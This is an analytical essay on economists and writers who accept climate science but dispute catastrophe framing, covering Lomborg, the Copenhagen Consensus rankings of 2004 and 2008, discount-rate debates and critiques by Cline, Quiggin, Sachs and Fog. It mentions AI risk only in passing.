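# Cost-benefit critics of climate catastrophe warnings, from the Copenhagen Consensus to the lukewarmers, and what they show about AI risk

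## What the critics accepted, what they disputed, and the economics needed to follow them

Since the early 1990s some economists and writers have accepted that greenhouse gases warm the planet but argued that governments waste money when they treat the warming as a catastrophe. The best known is Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist who founded the Copenhagen Consensus, a project in which economists rank ways of spending money on the world's problems by the good they do. The economists Thomas Schelling and Richard Tol made related arguments in academic work. The lukewarmers, a loose set of columnists, bloggers and a few scientists, expect human-caused warming to be mild and oppose rapid, costly cuts in emissions. Since 2023 people have made similar arguments about warnings that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe.

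Most of the climate dispute is over economics, and a surprising amount of it depends on one number, the rate at which economists mark down losses far in the future.

### The argument in four steps

The critics' position, stated in full, goes like this:

1. Warming is real, and people cause most of it.
2. The damage it is likely to do is moderate.
3. Rapid cuts in emissions cost more than they save.
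4. The same money would do more good elsewhere.

Lomborg has mostly accepted without qualification that global warming is real and man-made. He said so in *Cool It* (Lomborg 2007), the slides for a talk at the London School of Economics, and in *The Costs of Inaction* (Lomborg 2014), his testimony to the budget committee of the US Senate. He hedged a little in a later piece for Imprimis (2023), the magazine of Hillsdale College, where he mentioned a scientific dispute over how much of the warming is man-made, declined to take a side, and conceded that "to some large extent" it is.

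By moderate damage he means a few percent of income. In 2014 he told the senators that unchecked warming would cost the United States about 1.8% of its gross domestic product (GDP) a year by 2100. In his slides at the Canon Institute for Global Studies (2024), the average person's income by the end of the century would be 450% of today's without climate damage and 434% with it, a loss of 3.6%.

Lomborg's figures rest largely on the work of William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who won a Nobel prize in 2018 for his research on climate. A recent edition of Nordhaus's model, presented in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023), gives a similar estimate, with damage of 3.12% of world output for 3°C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures. Published studies supplied 1.62 percentage points of that total. A study of tipping points, meaning abrupt shifts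 in the climate system, added 1 point, and Barrage and Nordhaus added the last 0.5 by their own judgement, for impacts that nobody has reliably measured. The published studies generally leave out biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest. The total is almost double that of the 2016 edition, and Barrage and Nordhaus warn against applying the formula to warming much above 4°C. So Lomborg reports the central estimate of a mainstream model fairly enough, but that estimate has been rising, and it is least reliable for the outcomes that worry people most.

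A world average also does not show who bears the losses. The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Discounting for climate change* that the standard models treat everyone alive at a given time as equally well off, although poorer countries will probably suffer the worst impacts.

The claim about costs depends on the policy and the period considered. Lomborg's testimony compared several policies. A globally coordinated carbon tax, set at the optimal level in Nordhaus's model, would cost the world $1.5 trillion and avoid $5 trillion of damage, both in today's values. Lomborg agrees that this tax would be worth its cost but thinks nobody will enact it. In the version he considered realistic, rich countries cut emissions sharply, poor countries join only in the next century, and inefficient regulation doubles the cost. Policy and remaining climate damage together would then cost the United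 States around 3% of GDP a year by 2100 (2.8% in his summary, 3.1% in the body of the text), compared with 1.8% for doing nothing.

Lomborg's claim that rapid cuts cost more than they save is therefore largely about bad policy and the years up to 2100. The cut-off matters a good deal because he concedes that, even under an efficient policy to hold warming to 2°C, American benefits don't overtake American costs until the early 2090s but clearly exceed them in the century after.

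The last step rests on opportunity cost, which is the good that the same money or attention would have done in its best other use. Greaves cites Lomborg's 2001 book, in which he argued that many unfunded development projects in poor countries offer higher returns than mitigation (cutting greenhouse gas emissions). She also separates two questions that this argument tends to conflate: whether mitigation is better than consuming the money now, and whether it is better than the best alternative investment. Mitigation can easily be better than consumption and still be worse than some other project. So Lomborg's comparison, even where it is correct, does not show that climate policy is a waste of money.

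### Who accepts which steps

Matt Ridley, a British science writer and perhaps the most prominent lukewarmer, distinguished his position from that of sceptics who think climate change is natural or imaginary. In *The polarisation of the climate debate has gone too far* (2015), he described recent warming as real, mostly man-made and set to continue, but unlikely to be dangerous.

People can also accept some of the steps and reject others. Nordhaus is the clearest case. Econlib's *Niskanen Center Ignores William Nordhaus* reproduces three totals from his older work, each of which adds climate damage to policy costs in today's values: $22.59 trillion for doing nothing, $19.52 trillion with the carbon tax he judged best, and $37.03 trillion for holding warming to 1.5°C. On those figures, the 1.5°C limit is far worse than doing nothing, but the tax saves about $3 trillion. Nordhaus does not side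 with the critics, although the first comparison alone would suggest that he does. Legal Planet's *Debunking the Denialists* (2012) quotes him as saying that waiting is costly and that the most efficient policy is to raise the price of emissions substantially.

Lomborg favours a tax too, at least in print. The Hoover Institution's *Climate Change Is Not an Apocalyptic Threat*, a summary of his views, recommends a moderate, slowly rising tax that would let temperatures climb 3.75°C by the end of the century. It also recommends a fivefold increase in spending on green energy research, to $100 billion a year.

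Lukewarmers mostly reject even that. Ridley endorsed a list of lukewarm beliefs in which the writer Marlo Lewis dismisses carbon taxes and tradable emission permits as either futile or more harmful than the problem they are meant to solve. Thomas Fuller, one exception among lukewarmers, argued for a carbon tax whose proceeds go back to the public in the comments under *Lukewarmers*, a 2015 Making Science Public post on the history of the word.

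The line between cost-benefit critics and deniers is not always clear in practice, because people who doubt the science that Lomborg accepts can use the same economics. In a 2012 exchange in The New York Review of Books, three scientists, Roger Cohen, William Happer and Richard Lindzen, granted that the world had warmed but dismissed the modelling evidence that human emissions explain the warming since 1970. They then used Nordhaus's own cost-benefit figures to argue for a fifty-year delay.

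The critics call what they oppose "alarmism". Cohen, Happer and Lindzen described climate alarmism as a hundred-billion-dollar industry, and the Steamboat Institute published one of Lomborg's talks as *The Cost of Climate Alarmism*. Their opponents dispute the word, with some reason, because it assumes that the warnings are exaggerated. Nordhaus replied that the three scientists had ignored the perils. A more neutral term is catastrophe framing, which means presenting a problem chiefly as a threat of disaster. The critics do have a point about public belief. Lomborg cites a survey in which about 60% of people in rich countries thought that global warming would likely or very likely end mankind, an outcome far worse than anything in Nordhaus's central estimates.

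### Cost-benefit analysis and the models behind it

Cost-benefit analysis adds up the monetary value today of a policy's gains and costs to judge whether, and how far, to pursue it. People often confuse two ways of stating the result: net benefit, which is benefits minus costs, and the benefit-cost ratio, which is benefits divided by costs. If a small scheme costs $1 million and returns $10 million, while a large one costs $100 million and returns $300 million, the small scheme has the better ratio, 10 against 3. But the large one has the greater net benefit, leaving society $200 million better off rather than $9 million.

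Cohen, Happer and Lindzen defended their fifty-year delay by saying that it had nearly the highest benefit-cost ratio of any policy Nordhaus tested. Nordhaus called this an elementary mistake and calculated that the delay would lose $3.5 trillion in net benefit, in 2012 prices. The three replied that the ratio is less sensitive to the discount rate. That may be true, but it doesn't make their argument sound, because ratios are useful for dividing a fixed budget among many small projects and are a poor guide to how far to cut emissions.

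Economists put a money value on avoided warming with an integrated assessment model, a computer model that links the economy, emissions, warming and damage. Nordhaus built DICE and a regional version, RICE, which supplied most of Lomborg's Senate figures. Tol's model is FUND. In DICE, economic output produces emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and warming reduces output by a share that grows with the square of the temperature rise, so a loss of 3.12% at 3°C becomes 12.5% at 6°C. The model then calculates the path of emission cuts that leaves people best off over time, counting both the cost of the cuts and the damage from warming.

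Economists use the same models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the money value of the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does. They run the model with and without the extra tonne and calculate the difference in damage in today's values. If the difference is $50, a measure that avoids a tonne of emissions is worth taking if it costs less than $50.

Two physical uncertainties can change these results. One is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Nordhaus used 3°C. Cohen, Happer and Lindzen reported that at 1°C his best policy would produce a loss of about $1 trillion instead of a gain of about $3 trillion, which helps explain why lukewarmers argue so hard for low values.

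The other is the shape of the risk. With a bell curve, probability falls so fast as outcomes get worse that the very worst add almost nothing to the expected, or average, loss. With a fat tail, probability falls slowly, and extreme outcomes stay likely enough to dominate the expected loss. Nordhaus compared the situation to roulette, where most spins bring somewhat more or less damage than expected, but landing on double zero means the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrates. Tail-risk policy is based mainly on reducing the chance of such losses rather than on the most likely outcome. Economists argued over its mathematics from 2009 onwards.

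### Discounting

Most climate damage arrives decades or centuries after the emissions. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which economists mark down a future gain or loss to give its value today:

value today = future value ÷ (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate and t the number of years. Take a loss of $1 trillion in 100 years. At 1.5% a year the divisor is about 4.43, and the loss is worth about $226 billion today. At 5% the divisor is about 131.5, and the loss is worth about $7.6 billion. The damage is identical in the two cases, yet the sum worth paying now to prevent it differs thirtyfold. The gap also widens with time:

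| Discount rate | $1 trillion in 50 years | in 100 years | in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $475 billion | $226 billion | $51 billion |
| 2% | $372 billion | $138 billion | $19 billion |
| 3% | $228 billion | $52 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 5% | $87 billion | $7.6 billion | $58 million |

Lomborg's testimony includes an example of how the discount rate affects the case for a policy. With Nordhaus's discounting, an efficient 2°C policy would spare the United States almost $7 trillion of damage at a cost of a little over $4 trillion, and a flat 3% rate gives much the same result. At 5%, the costs are more than twice the benefits. The discount rate was also central to the dispute over the first Copenhagen ranking, in 2004.

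The usual way to choose a rate is a rule that goes back to a 1928 paper by the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + η × g

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, or how much less a unit of well-being counts merely because it comes later. The term g is growth in consumption per person, and η is aversion to inequality, or how much less an extra dollar counts when it goes to someone richer. For a person with twice the income, a dollar counts half as much if η is 1 and a quarter as much if η is 2. The rule therefore discounts future losses both because they come later and because the people who bear them will probably be richer.

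Greaves sets out the values behind the most famous disagreement, between Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern, who led a British government review of climate economics. Stern used 0.1% for pure time preference, 1 for inequality aversion and 1.3% for growth, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus used 1%, 2 and 2%, which gives 5%. Greaves attributes their dispute over how much to cut emissions almost entirely to that difference. Pure time preference accounts for only 0.9 of the 3.6 points, although people often describe the dispute as being about whether later generations count for less. The other 2.7 points come from Nordhaus's assumption of faster growth and his *greater* aversion to inequality, which in this setting means reluctance to tax poorer people now for the sake of richer people later.

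The growth rate, g, is a forecast and can turn out wrong. If people became poorer, g would be negative and the rule would give their losses more weight. The critics rely on this forecast twice. An income of 450% of today's by 2100 implies growth of roughly 2% a year, which makes the damage look small relative to future wealth and raises the rate at which the critics discount that damage.

Pure time preference is an ethical choice. The case for a zero rate is impartiality, because curing a headache does as much good in one year as in another. But the economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on plausible-looking assumptions, a zero rate would oblige people to save over two thirds of their income for later generations. Other economists answer that a higher η avoids this result. Inequality aversion is also mostly an ethical choice, though it contains a factual question about how quickly extra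 money stops improving people's lives. In a model that tracked rich and poor separately, a higher η could also favour *more* climate action, because the model would give extra weight to climate victims who are poorer than the people paying for mitigation.

Barrage and Nordhaus agree that both parameters are normative, but set them to match market interest rates and returns on capital. They again reason from opportunity cost. If other investments earn more, a climate project with a low return leaves the future poorer than it could be. *We must discount, but how much?* from Shaping Tomorrow's World gives the standard reply that governments should take a wider ethical view than investors in financial markets do.

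The economist Martin Weitzman proposed that when experts disagree about the discount rate, governments should average the present values that the different rates produce. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) recounts that he fitted his version to the preferences of 2,160 economists. Suppose 1.5% and 5% are equally likely to be right. The average present value of the trillion-dollar loss is then $117 billion, which corresponds to a single rate of about 2.2%, well below the midpoint of 3.25%. Over longer periods, the average depends even more on the low rate. Greaves notes that Weitzman never gave this procedure a fundamental justification, and that the economist Christian Gollier got the opposite result by averaging future values instead.

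Expert opinion on the discount rate does at least cluster. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, in *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, compared surveys of 197 economists and 29 philosophers. A rate of 2% fell within the acceptable range of 77% of the economists and of all but one of the philosophers who gave a range, though only 15 philosophers gave any numbers. Fewer than 20% of the economists would go above 5%. They then fed the answers into a recent update of a prominent integrated assessment model. Using the median view from either discipline, the model gave a social cost of carbon of slightly more than $200 a tonne in 2020 and limited warming to 1.5°C by 2100. In Nordhaus's older work, that target cost $17.5 trillion more than the best policy. The discount rate may not explain all of that reversal, since the models differ too.

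## 1992 to 2004: the opportunity-cost argument and the first Copenhagen ranking

About a decade before Lomborg made the argument famous, Thomas Schelling asked whether money for climate policy would do more good as help for poor countries. The Australian economist John Quiggin credits Schelling with the idea in *Copenhagen review* (2005). Schelling explained the reasoning behind it in his 1992 presidential address to the American Economic Association.

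Schelling pointed out that rich economies depend very little on the climate, because farming is a small part of them. Poor countries are more exposed, since many of their people live by farming. But as a country grows richer, its people move out of farming, and it can afford clinics, irrigation and sea walls. He concluded that poor countries' best defence against warming was probably their own development, and that they should not give up growth to cut emissions.

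He also pointed out that rich countries would pay for most of the early cuts, while the main beneficiaries would be people living in today's poor countries many decades from now. If those countries' economies keep growing, these people will be much better off than people there are today. So a European who wants to help Bangladeshis by cutting emissions has to explain why those born in 2080 should come before those alive now.

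It's reasonable to ask whether money for cutting emissions would do more good if spent on the poor, and the question doesn't require doubting climate science. But it assumes that governments would otherwise spend the money on the poor, which is a claim about politics. It also assumes that extra wealth can make up for a damaged climate, which the economist William Cline disputed in his chapter of *Global Crises, Global Solutions* (Lomborg 2004). If a society invested 1% of its income for the victims of warming instead of cutting emissions, Cline argued, the machines and buildings would wear out in 10 to 15 years and new schools would educate only today's children, whereas the benefits of emission cuts last about two centuries. His objection is somewhat overstated, because people can reinvest the returns, and educated parents tend to raise educated children. But people would have to keep reinvesting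 for two hundred years, and Cline had reason to doubt that they would.

### The Skeptical Environmentalist

Lomborg turned Schelling's question into a popular argument in *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, published in Danish in 1998 and in English in 2001. Most of the book argues that environmental problems are milder than campaigners claim. On warming, as Quiggin notes, Lomborg instead accepted that it was happening and attacked the cost of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for industrial countries but not developing ones.

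Lomborg made two claims that people still repeat. The first was that Kyoto, even if countries kept to it all century, would delay warming by only about six years, so the temperature otherwise expected in 2094 would arrive in 2100. The second was that the world could give everyone clean drinking water and sanitation for roughly what Kyoto would cost in a single year.

Lomborg's six-year figure is a reasonable summary of how little Kyoto would do by 2100, and even Cline, who wanted much stronger action, called the treaty disappointing. But the figure is a poor measure of the treaty's worth because it stops at 2100, which is about when the yearly benefits begin to exceed the yearly costs in Cline's calculations. Those benefits keep growing afterward.

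The comparison with clean water has a different problem. Quiggin points out that the cheapest way to cut emissions would be a global market in which rich countries buy emission rights from poor ones, which could spend the money on water. Lomborg replied that such large transfers made the market politically impossible. But if voters in rich countries would refuse to pay poor countries for emission rights, it's hard to see why they would pay for water pipes there and get nothing in return.

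Natural scientists mostly attacked the rest of the book. *Scientific American* ran a set of critical essays in January 2002 under the heading "Misleading Math about the Earth". In *Nature*, the ecologists Stuart Pimm and Jeff Harvey complained that about 5% of the references were to news sources and 30% to web pages, many of which had not been peer reviewed. They also likened Lomborg's method to that of Holocaust deniers. The legal scholar David Schoenbrod and his student Christi Wilson defended the book, judging it "largely free from factual errors". Much of this dispute concerned forests, species and pesticides rather than the opportunity-cost argument. Kathryn Schulz addressed that argument in *Grist*, asking why Lomborg weighed the environment only against hospitals and childcare, and never against defence spending or subsidies to industry.

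In January 2003 the Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty, which investigate complaints about researchers, ruled that the book was objectively dishonest because Lomborg had presented the evidence in a systematically one-sided way. They did not find that he had done so deliberately or through gross negligence, and they cited his lack of expertise in the fields he covered. In December the Danish science ministry annulled the ruling, objecting, among other things, that the committees had not identified specific errors or shown that they had authority over a book of this kind. In March 2004 the committees declined to reopen the case.

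Lomborg's supporters treat the annulment as an acquittal. His critics correctly answer that the ministry faulted the procedure and never assessed the book. But the original ruling was weak evidence of dishonesty, because it didn't identify the errors. Neither decision helps much in judging what Lomborg wrote about Kyoto.

### How eight economists ranked 17 proposals

By then Lomborg was running the Environmental Assessment Institute, which the Danish government had set up, and had announced the Copenhagen Consensus. Three of the institute's seven board members resigned in protest, saying the project had little to do with the institute's purpose. The government and The Economist supported the project.

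The panel's statement, *Copenhagen Consensus: The Results*, describes its task as finding the best ways to improve the world's welfare, and poor countries' welfare in particular, if governments had an extra $50 billion. The members were Jagdish Bhagwati, Robert Fogel, Bruno Frey, Justin Yifu Lin, Douglass North, Thomas Schelling, Vernon Smith and Nancy Stokey. Fogel, North and Smith already had Nobel prizes, and Schelling won his the following year.

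The exercise went like this:

1. The panel cut a long list of problems, drawn from United Nations assessments, down to ten "challenges", such as hunger, civil war and climate change.
2. For each challenge the organisers commissioned a paper proposing solutions and two critical commentaries.
3. The economists met in Copenhagen for five days in May 2004, questioned the authors and critics, and then discussed the proposals in private.
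4. Each member ranked the proposals, and the panel took the median of the eight rankings.

The papers contained 32 proposals by most counts, though The Economist, in its 2004 report on the meeting, counted 38. The panel left out any proposal that fewer than five members had ranked, usually because they thought the evidence too thin. That left 17:

| Rating | Proposals, with rank |
|---|---|
| Very good | 1 HIV/AIDS control; 2 micronutrients for malnourished people; 3 freer trade; 4 malaria control |
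| Good | 5 new farm technologies; 6 to 8 three water projects; 9 cheaper business start-ups |
| Fair | 10 easier migration for skilled workers; 11 infant and child nutrition; 12 fewer underweight births; 13 basic health services |
| Bad | 14 guest-worker programmes; 15 optimal carbon tax; 16 Kyoto Protocol; 17 value-at-risk carbon tax |

The case for the top-ranked project, a package of HIV/AIDS measures, was strong. The panel expected it to prevent nearly 30 million infections by 2010 for $27 billion. One part of it, condoms combined with treatment for sex workers, had benefits nearly 500 times its costs.

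The three health and nutrition programmes in the top four would cost $27 billion, $12 billion and $13 billion, slightly more in total than the $50 billion budget. Nothing from fifth place down would have received any money, so whether a carbon tax came fifth or fifteenth made no difference to the budget. The ranking damaged climate policy by labelling the climate proposals "bad", which, as The Economist explained, meant that the panel thought their costs exceeded their benefits.

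### Cline's climate paper

Cline, who worked at the Center for Global Development in Washington, had favoured strong emission cuts since the early 1990s. The two most important choices in his paper were to set pure time preference at zero and to count costs and benefits over 300 years. Setting pure time preference at zero meant that he discounted future losses only because later generations will probably be richer. He chose 300 years because the deep ocean takes about that long to begin reversing the build-up of carbon dioxide in the air.

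In his calculations, Cline used a discount rate that varied from decade to decade with growth in consumption per person. The 1.5% usually attributed to him is the paper's example of the rate when that growth is 1% a year. With the same growth, Nordhaus's method at the time gave about 4%. At 4%, spending $1 today is justified only if it avoids roughly $2,500 of damage 200 years from now, whereas at 1.5% about $20 is enough.

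Cline changed some of the inputs to the 1999 version of Nordhaus's DICE model. Changing only pure time preference, from an initial 3% to zero, raised the best carbon tax for 2055 from $33 to $240 per tonne of carbon. His other changes raised it to $367, or about $100 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The most important of these was a much higher forecast of emissions without any policy, 21 billion tonnes of carbon in 2100 against Nordhaus's 13 billion. Cline rejected more optimistic scenarios because they had clean technology spreading without a carbon tax to encourage it, but he was more confident than he should have been that this wouldn't happen.

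Cline then evaluated three policies. The first was an optimal carbon tax, with every country charging the same rate and keeping its own revenue. The second was Kyoto, assuming that all the industrial countries, including the United States, would hold their emissions 5% below the 1990 level for three centuries. The third was a "value-at-risk" tax to limit exposure to very high damage. The table below gives his totals for the optimal tax, Kyoto, and a much stricter cap from his earlier work that he tested for comparison. All figures are present values at 1990 prices, and the final column is calculated by subtraction.

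| Policy | Benefits | Costs | Benefit-cost ratio | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal carbon tax | $271 trillion | $128 trillion | 2.1 | $143 trillion |
| Kyoto, whole world | $166 trillion | $94 trillion | 1.77 | $72 trillion |
| Kyoto, industrial countries only | $55 trillion | $94 trillion | 0.58 | −$39 trillion |
| Emissions held at 4 billion tonnes of carbon | $435 trillion | $420 trillion | 1.04 | $15 trillion |

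The ratios usually quoted for the optimal tax and Kyoto, about 2 and 1.7, are therefore accurate. But Kyoto has a serious problem that its ratio doesn't show. The countries that pay for the treaty get back only 58 cents on the dollar. Cline called their reluctance understandable and judged the treaty better than nothing. Even under his optimal tax, which would cut emissions by 35 to 40% early on, warming would reach 5.4°C by 2300, compared with 7.3°C if nobody acts.

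### The tax that came last

Banks use value-at-risk to estimate a loss they are very unlikely to exceed. Cline applied the idea to climate sensitivity. A 2001 study by Andronova and Schlesinger had put its 90% range at 1.0°C to 9.3°C, leaving a 5% chance of a higher value. Cline's third option was a carbon tax designed for a sensitivity of 9.3°C, instead of the 2.9°C used in DICE. The panel ranked this tail-risk policy 17th out of 17.

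According to the Copenhagen Consensus statement, the economists rejected all three climate proposals because they thought the costs were likely to exceed the benefits. They agreed that governments must address warming but considered an abrupt shift to lower emissions "needlessly expensive". They were interested in a tax that would start much lower and rise gradually, but didn't rank it because nobody had presented it in detail. They also wanted more money for research into cheaper ways of cutting emissions. They gave no separate reason for ranking the value-at-risk tax below the other two proposals.

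Those are reasonable objections to the optimal tax, but they don't really address the value-at-risk tax. Fire insurance can be sensible even though the buyer will probably pay more in premiums than they get back. To reject a policy against a one-in-twenty disaster, the panel needed to argue that the disaster was less likely or less harmful than Cline thought, or too expensive to insure against.

The panel could have made a decent case with two arguments that its statement leaves out. First, Cline's method calculates costs and benefits as though the bad outcome were certain, so the resulting ratio isn't comparable with the 2.1 for the optimal tax. A proper expected-value calculation would weight the bad outcome by its probability and also count the money wasted if sensitivity turned out to be ordinary. Second, in a model run with the higher sensitivity, warming doesn't reach the full 9.3°C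 until 2285, because the oceans take so long to warm.

Cline made some allowance for catastrophe even in calculating the optimal tax. He used a damage formula by Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who put the chance of a catastrophe at 1.2% for 2.5°C of warming and 6.8% for 6°C, with losses of 22% to 44% of income depending on the region.

### Mendelsohn and Manne against Cline

Robert Mendelsohn of Yale and Alan Manne of Stanford wrote the two commentaries on Cline's paper. Lomborg (2006) summarizes Mendelsohn's case in *Climate Change*. Mendelsohn argued that Cline wanted people to pay heavily now for damage that later generations would cause, and that it would be fairer for those generations to pay if they chose to. He also argued that Cline had picked an artificially low discount rate to make distant damage look large, and had relied on older damage studies that ignored adaptation and the benefits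 of some warming.

The complaint about old studies is the weakest of these. Cline discussed older estimates, but the damage formula he used allows for adaptation and treats warming of up to 1.25°C as beneficial.

Most economists agreed with Mendelsohn on discounting in 2004, as Cline accepted. Opinion has since moved considerably towards Cline, and most economists surveyed by Nesje and colleagues accepted a 2% rate, not far from Cline's 1.5%. Cline's opening tax of roughly $150 per tonne of carbon is about $41 per tonne of carbon dioxide, about a fifth of the social cost of carbon that Nesje and colleagues calculated from the median expert view. Inflation and the later date explain part of that gap, but Cline's tax would no longer look extreme, as it did in 2004.

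Mendelsohn is partly right about who should pay. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, so people emitting it today cause some of the damage two centuries from now and should pay part of the cost. But there is a good economic case for starting with a modest carbon tax, which brings about the cheapest cuts first. In the DICE model, cutting emissions by 10% in 2045 costs 0.03% of world output, while cutting them by half costs 0.97%, more than thirty times as much.

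Mendelsohn and Manne both wanted such a tax. In a Denver Post report from Copenhagen, *US Told Tax Can Control Warming*, Tatum (2004) put Mendelsohn's proposal at $12 per tonne of carbon and Manne's at $2, with later increases if necessary. (The Economist attributed the $2 figure to Mendelsohn.) Nordhaus and Boyer, who discounted the future much more heavily than Cline, had recommended $9 for 2005. Cline, both his official critics and the leading modeller therefore all thought some carbon tax was worth its cost, but the world's newspapers reported that eight eminent economists had rated action on climate change a bad investment.

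### Was the result built into the design?

The economist Jeffrey Sachs made that mismatch central to his attack on the project. In *Seeking a global solution* (2004), he argued that with more time the headline might have been that the panel supported a carbon tax. The panel's own statement does point that way, though I would not put it more strongly than his "might".

 

Sachs also objected to the budget of $50 billion over five years, which comes to $10 billion a year, or about 0.03% of rich countries' income. He argued that such a small sum favours cheap, self-contained projects over large ones, citing health as well as climate. Anne Mills, who wrote the paper on disease, found benefits of 3.9 times the cost for a broad package of health services and warned that AIDS and malaria programmes would need stronger health services to succeed. The panel rated basic health services only "fair".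 Lomborg replied that $50 billion was optimistic but realistic, and that with more money the list would still show where to spend it first.

That reply works for bednets and vitamins but not for Cline's proposals, the cheapest of which would cost $94 trillion over three centuries, nearly 1,900 times the $50 billion budget. A reader commenting under Quiggin's review noticed the discrepancy and asked where the $50 billion had come from. A carbon tax also wouldn't have drawn on the $50 billion, because governments would collect revenue from it and the costs would fall on the wider economy. Some panel members argued similarly that governments should adopt free trade regardless of the budget because it required no spending, but nobody seems to have extended that reasoning to a low tax on carbon.

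Quiggin's version of the objection is that the panel treated climate change as a foreign aid project. Lomborg had excluded spending such as military budgets from the comparison because its purpose was not to do good abroad. But rich countries would cut emissions partly to protect themselves, and no aid ministry would pay for the cuts. This objection succeeds, and it applies to Schelling's argument too. Showing that AIDS prevention beats a carbon tax helps a government divide an aid budget but not decide whether to tax carbon.

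The complaints about the panel's membership are less convincing. Sachs wanted natural scientists and public health specialists on it, and thought five days far too short for economists to learn so many unfamiliar subjects. Quiggin thought the members leaned to the right and listed obvious candidates who were missing, including Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen. Lomborg answered that economists are trained to compare priorities. A different panel might well have avoided calling the climate proposals "bad", but it would probably still have ranked them below AIDS and malaria, because the top four proposals had benefits of at least ten times their costs. The benefits of Cline's optimal tax were 2.1 times its costs, even with discounting that favoured it.

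Quiggin went further and called the whole project a political stunt, designed to produce a predetermined result. The Economist's correspondent, who sat in on the private discussions, denied that anyone had rigged it. He described the panel as far from compliant, noted that Lomborg had given the climate paper to a supporter of Kyoto, and reported that all eight members rejected Cline's proposals. A parallel forum of young people, who heard the same presentations, ranked climate ninth out of ten. The magazine backed the project, so its account was not neutral, but Quiggin himself wrote that the panellists had approached the task fairly, and there is no good evidence that anyone fixed the votes.

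The choice of options is harder to defend. *Copenhagen collapse* (Quiggin, 2005) reproduces a February 2005 report in The Economist in which several participants said there had been confusion over whether they were ranking uses of aid money or the world's problems in general. Schelling called it misleading to present climate change as "bad" at the bottom of the list and said he would have ranked a modest proposal higher. Mendelsohn worried that "climate change was set up to fail", saying Cline's position was so far from the mainstream that he had no choice but to reject it. Lomborg denied any such intention, though he accepted that a small carbon tax or spending on research would have ranked higher. Cline was unhappy with how the project had portrayed climate change but still thought the attempt worthwhile.

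## 2008 to 2012: how the design of the later rankings shaped their results

For its next general ranking, in May 2008, the Copenhagen Consensus commissioned a much more conventional climate paper than Cline's, from Gary Yohe of Wesleyan University, Richard Tol, and Richard Richels and Geoffrey Blanford of the Electric Power Research Institute. They discounted the future at 5% a year, falling to 4% by 2100, and used a modest carbon price of $20 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Emission cuts still came last, 30th out of 30.

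### Different ways to spend $800 billion

The eight economists on the panel had an imaginary $75 billion to spend over four years. Yohe, Tol and colleagues (2008), in *The Challenge of Global Warming*, called a four-year horizon "virtually meaningless" for climate policy. They assumed instead that the world would keep spending the same share of its income, about 0.05%, through this century and beyond. That comes to $18 billion a year at first, and the total has a present value of $800 billion. Most of it is income that people lose when a carbon price pushes them towards more expensive energy, rather than government spending.

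Every package in the table costs $800 billion. The final column is calculated by subtraction.

| Package | Benefits | Benefit-cost ratio | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emission cuts only, same share of income every year | $685 billion | 0.9 | −$115 billion |
| Energy research and emission cuts | $1,717 billion | 2.1 | $917 billion |
| Energy research, emission cuts and health measures | $2,129 billion | 2.7 | $1,329 billion |
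| Emission cuts only, flexible timing | $2,676 billion | 3.3 | $1,876 billion |
| The same, with uncertain climate sensitivity | $5,483 billion | 6.9 | $4,683 billion |

Emission cuts alone fail in the first row largely because of the rules imposed on them. Only rich countries take part before 2100, and the yearly limit makes them cut too much early on and too little later. Without that limit, emissions in 2050 are 43 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, barely below the 44 billion expected with no policy, but in 2100 they are 20 billion instead of 67 billion. Yohe and colleagues credit the flexible version's higher ratio to timing, but that can't be the whole explanation, because that version also has every country taking part.

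The last row replaces a single climate sensitivity of 3°C with a range from 0.5°C to 7.5°C. Yohe and colleagues gave the top value a probability of only 1.4%, but high sensitivities do so much damage that the expected benefits double.

The panel had some reason to prefer the less favorable figures. The flexible plan relies on people late this century to make enormous emissions cuts that earlier generations put off, and Yohe and colleagues admit that such a commitment would be very hard to enforce. The 2.7 for the package they recommended also slightly overstates the value of climate policy, because nearly all of the improvement from 2.1 comes from $1 billion of bednets and rehydration treatment for children, which they expected to bring $409 billion in benefits. They valued preventing a malaria death in Africa at $100,000, whereas the panel's paper on disease used $15,000.

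Even so, a benefit-cost ratio of 2.1 is well above one, but the panel ranked research combined with emission cuts 29th. Vitamin A and zinc supplements for children came first. They would cost $60 million a year and bring more than $1 billion in benefits, according to Scoop's *The Copenhagen Consensus and Global Warming*, a New Zealand news report. The panel ranked energy research alone 14th. Yohe and colleagues had not proposed it as a separate policy, so the panel took the option from a commentary by Chris Green, a climate economist at McGill University.

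Kåre Fog, a Danish critic of Lomborg, found a flaw in how the panel compared these proposals. In *Criticism of "Copenhagen Consensus 2008"*, on his website Lomborg-errors, he points out that the climate papers used a discount rate of 4% or more, while the other papers' ratios used 3%. A benefit a century away counts about 2.6 times as much at 3% as at 4%. Green's ratio for energy research was 16 at 4% and 28.5 at 3%, which is higher than the ratios for malaria treatment (20) and heart disease treatment (25). The panel instead ranked energy research one place below tuberculosis treatment, the last project the budget could cover. Emission cuts alone needed only 17% more benefit to break even, so at a 3% rate their benefits would probably have exceeded their costs.

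Fog calls this cheating. Tol told him that the climate models would have needed extensive recalibration to use a different rate, so the other papers, which used simpler methods, should have adopted the climate rate. His explanation makes rigging unlikely, but the ratios still aren't comparable, and the panel could have used the 3% figure that Green had supplied.

### Yohe against Lomborg

In August 2008 Yohe and Lomborg quarrelled in The Guardian over a paper by Yohe. Lomborg had written that, according to the paper, warming would remain a net benefit to the world until about 2070. In *Björn Lomborg has been a persistent global warming naysayer*, Yohe (2008) called this a "deliberate distortion of our conclusions". He said the paper had found gains for developed countries from modest warming, and immediate losses for poor ones.

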